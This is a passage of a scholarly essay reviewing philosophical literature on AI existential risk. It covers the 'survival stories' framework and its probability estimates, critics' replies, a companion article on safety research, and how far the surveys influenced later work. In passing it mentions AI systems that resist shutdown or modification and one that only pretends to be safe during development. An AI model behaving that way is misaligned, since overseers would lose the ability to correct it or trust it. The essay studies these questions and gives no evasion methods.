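*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) is the clearest case of a later paper borrowing from the survey. It takes the word "supernumerosity" and the point that millions of AI systems at roughly the human level could be dangerous without any superintelligence. It uses this point against people who expect progress to stop before AI becomes powerful enough to threaten us. The idea was Karnofsky's, but the paper cites the survey for the name.

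### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues organise the debate around two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and each can fail in two main ways. The first is false if the science proves too difficult (a technical plateau) or if people ban the research (a cultural plateau). The second is false if powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us (alignment) or if people can reliably detect and disable any that would destroy us (oversight). They compare these four "survival stories" to slices of Swiss cheese, because humanity is destroyed only if a danger gets through the holes in all four. "Destroyed" includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not merely living under the political control of AI.

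This arrangement puts the burden of explanation on the sceptic. Vold and Harris, and Bales and colleagues, ask whether the case for danger succeeds, so a sceptic can answer by pointing to a weak step. Cappelen and colleagues ask sceptics which survival story they believe and why. That is a fair question, but asking it doesn't show that the stories are unlikely to come true, and a sceptic who thinks all four are fairly likely doesn't have to choose between them.

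The method also gives a way to calculate the risk of destruction, which is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has an 18% chance, the risk is about 0.1%. Cappelen and colleagues think an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in the survival stories to rule out a significant risk. The 0.1% figure requires 82% confidence in each story, which may be harder to justify than it seems, because each later layer has to hold even when the earlier ones have failed, perhaps for related reasons.

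They also consider a period of a few thousand years, which makes the plateaus much harder to defend. A ban with a one in a thousand chance of collapsing each year would have about a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The journal *Philosophy of AI* invited replies, and Cappelen and colleagues answered four of them. Dung's reply matters most for the method. He pointed out that aligned AI systems might restrain misaligned ones, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the four stories, and that there may be other, unlisted ways to survive. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on the risk, whereas Carlsmith's figure is a lower limit.

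Cappelen and colleagues accepted the fifth story and agreed in principle that their figure is an upper limit, but doubted that it is far too high. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. This comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people have long experience of parties but none of surviving superintelligence. Adding one story can also change the estimate substantially. If Dung's story had a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed, it would halve the estimate from about 6% to 3%.

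Another critic, Rory Svarc, argued that conflict needn't lead to destruction, since countries have conflicting goals and usually don't wipe each other out. Cappelen and colleagues replied that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, which might not work against a much more powerful opponent. They were sympathetic to his further point that a desire for power may not be strong enough to cause extinction. They need instrumental convergence only to make alignment a few percentage points less likely, which is a much more modest use of the thesis than Vold and Harris make in their fourth premise. They also suggested that instrumental convergence would be more dangerous if people treated AI systems badly, for example by constantly destroying and replacing them.

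Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that anger about automation might lead to a ban on AI research. Cappelen and colleagues found little precedent for this. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Cappelen and colleagues added that unrest in one country would do little to stop research in another.

Kate Vredenburgh raised the possibility of people surviving for a very long time in poverty because AI systems had taken most of the resources. Cappelen and colleagues quoted her remark about competition for resources, which refers to Bales and colleagues, apparently to the survey. Cappelen and colleagues admitted that their definition left this outcome out, but asked why AI systems that took enough to leave people at subsistence level would stop there.

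### The companion article on safety

Bales and colleagues announced in a footnote that a separate article would cover proposals for developing AI safely. Two of the three, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, published it in *Philosophy Compass* in 2025 as *Artificial Intelligence: Approaches to Safety*. They concentrate on research to which philosophers can contribute most, and describe four kinds:

- **Ethical AI:** giving AI systems human goals, values and ethical principles.
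- **Scalable oversight:** supervising systems that are much more capable than the people who designed them.
- **Interpretability:** working out how complex machine learning models produce their results.
- **Corrigibility:** making sure that powerful systems won't resist being shut down or modified.

Each of these addresses a step in the 2024 survey. For instance, corrigibility is a response to the worry that AI systems will resist being switched off, and interpretability could help expose a system that only pretends to be safe during development.

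Splitting the subject into two articles lets someone who rejects the arguments for catastrophe still use the second, because a system that nobody understands or can correct could also do ordinary harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey covered both subjects together and placed the sceptics under "do nothing" in a list of possible responses.

The disadvantage is that nobody can judge the size of the risk without judging the remedies. Carlsmith gave a 40% probability to his premise about the difficulty of alignment. If safety research reduced that to 10% and his other figures stayed the same, his total would fall from about 5% to about 1.3%. Pinker objects that designers can simply make AI safe, and Bales and colleagues reply that this may be hard in practice. Readers of the 2024 survey need the second article to find out what researchers are trying, but they may not know it exists, since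 it came out a year later.

Cappelen and colleagues attach a different plan to each survival story. They say that people who rely on a cultural plateau should be ready to push for a ban after an accident. People who rely on alignment should create conditions in which AI systems are happy to live alongside us, and those who rely on oversight should monitor systems closely and try very hard to prevent accidents. All four kinds of research in the companion article belong to alignment or oversight, and none would help anyone negotiate or enforce a ban.

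### How much influence this shows

These citations show that philosophers working on AI risk know the *Philosophy Compass* survey, but not that it changed anybody's mind. An author may cite a survey out of courtesy or to save space on background, and it is often hard for a reader to tell why.

Later authors' uses of the survey are weak evidence of its influence. Without it, Müller could have cited Bostrom for the meaning of instrumental convergence, Thorstad would have had two other definitions to criticise, and Cappelen and colleagues would have needed another word for "supernumerosity". It would be stronger evidence if others adopted the survey's own objection to the intelligence explosion, that we may be able to rank intelligence but not multiply it. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a closely related problem, that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep increasing, but they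 cite Chalmers and Thorstad for it.

Similar wording is also weak evidence that one paper drew on another, because nearly all these authors have read the same earlier works. Tarsney and Thorstad both quote Bostrom's 2012 account of instrumental convergence, and Bales and colleagues rely on it too. If two papers describe the thesis the same way, they may both have taken the description from Bostrom.

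Goldstein, who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, has also written with Kirk-Giannini, and the two are preparing a paper on whether one superintelligent system would be more dangerous than many. Goldstein may have learned about supernumerosity from Kirk-Giannini rather than from the survey, and we can't tell which from the citation.

Much of a survey's influence may not show up in citations. Vold and Harris hoped that university teachers would use their chapter in class, and a student who first learned about the subject there might never cite it. Reading lists and interviews with teachers would be better evidence of this kind of influence than citation counts.

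### Participants as surveyors

The early overviews came largely from one institute and its allies. The authors since 2021 are more varied, but they still take part in the debate they describe. This could affect which arguments they include, which objections they take seriously and which side's reply they present last. There is also a selection effect, because philosophers who dismiss the subject are unlikely to spend months surveying it.

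Müller's treatment of orthogonality shows how this can matter. He reports the objection that he and Cannon made to the thesis, along with Dung's defence of it. Bales and colleagues had replied to that objection by name, but Müller cites their survey in the same section without mentioning their reply. He may have left it out because he was covering a huge subject in a small space, but his readers learn about his objection without learning about one of the most direct replies to it.

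People usually defend such authors by saying that they have the expertise and report the objections, and the authors' record partly supports this. Bales and colleagues include critics of nearly every step, and Kirk-Giannini has also argued for reassuring conclusions. Thorstad uses Kirk-Giannini's 2023 paper with Goldstein to argue that language models understand morality too well to pursue badly stated goals whatever the consequences. Tarsney cites the same paper for the claim that AI agents built on language models are easier to align.

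Authors can also worry about existential risk and still judge a particular risk unlikely. In her profile for the Future of Life Institute, Vold writes that questions about humanity's precarious condition kept her up at night as a child, and she gives the Oxford chapter as an example of her work on existential safety. Yet she and Harris called the control problem a very low probability risk.

However, reporting an objection is a weaker safeguard than letting critics state it themselves, because the survey's author still chooses how to word the objection and where to end the discussion. Cappelen and colleagues are also participants in the debate, but their critics could reply in the same journal, and one critic persuaded them to add a survival story. An encyclopedia entry has no space for replies, so Müller's readers have to find the answer to his objection themselves.
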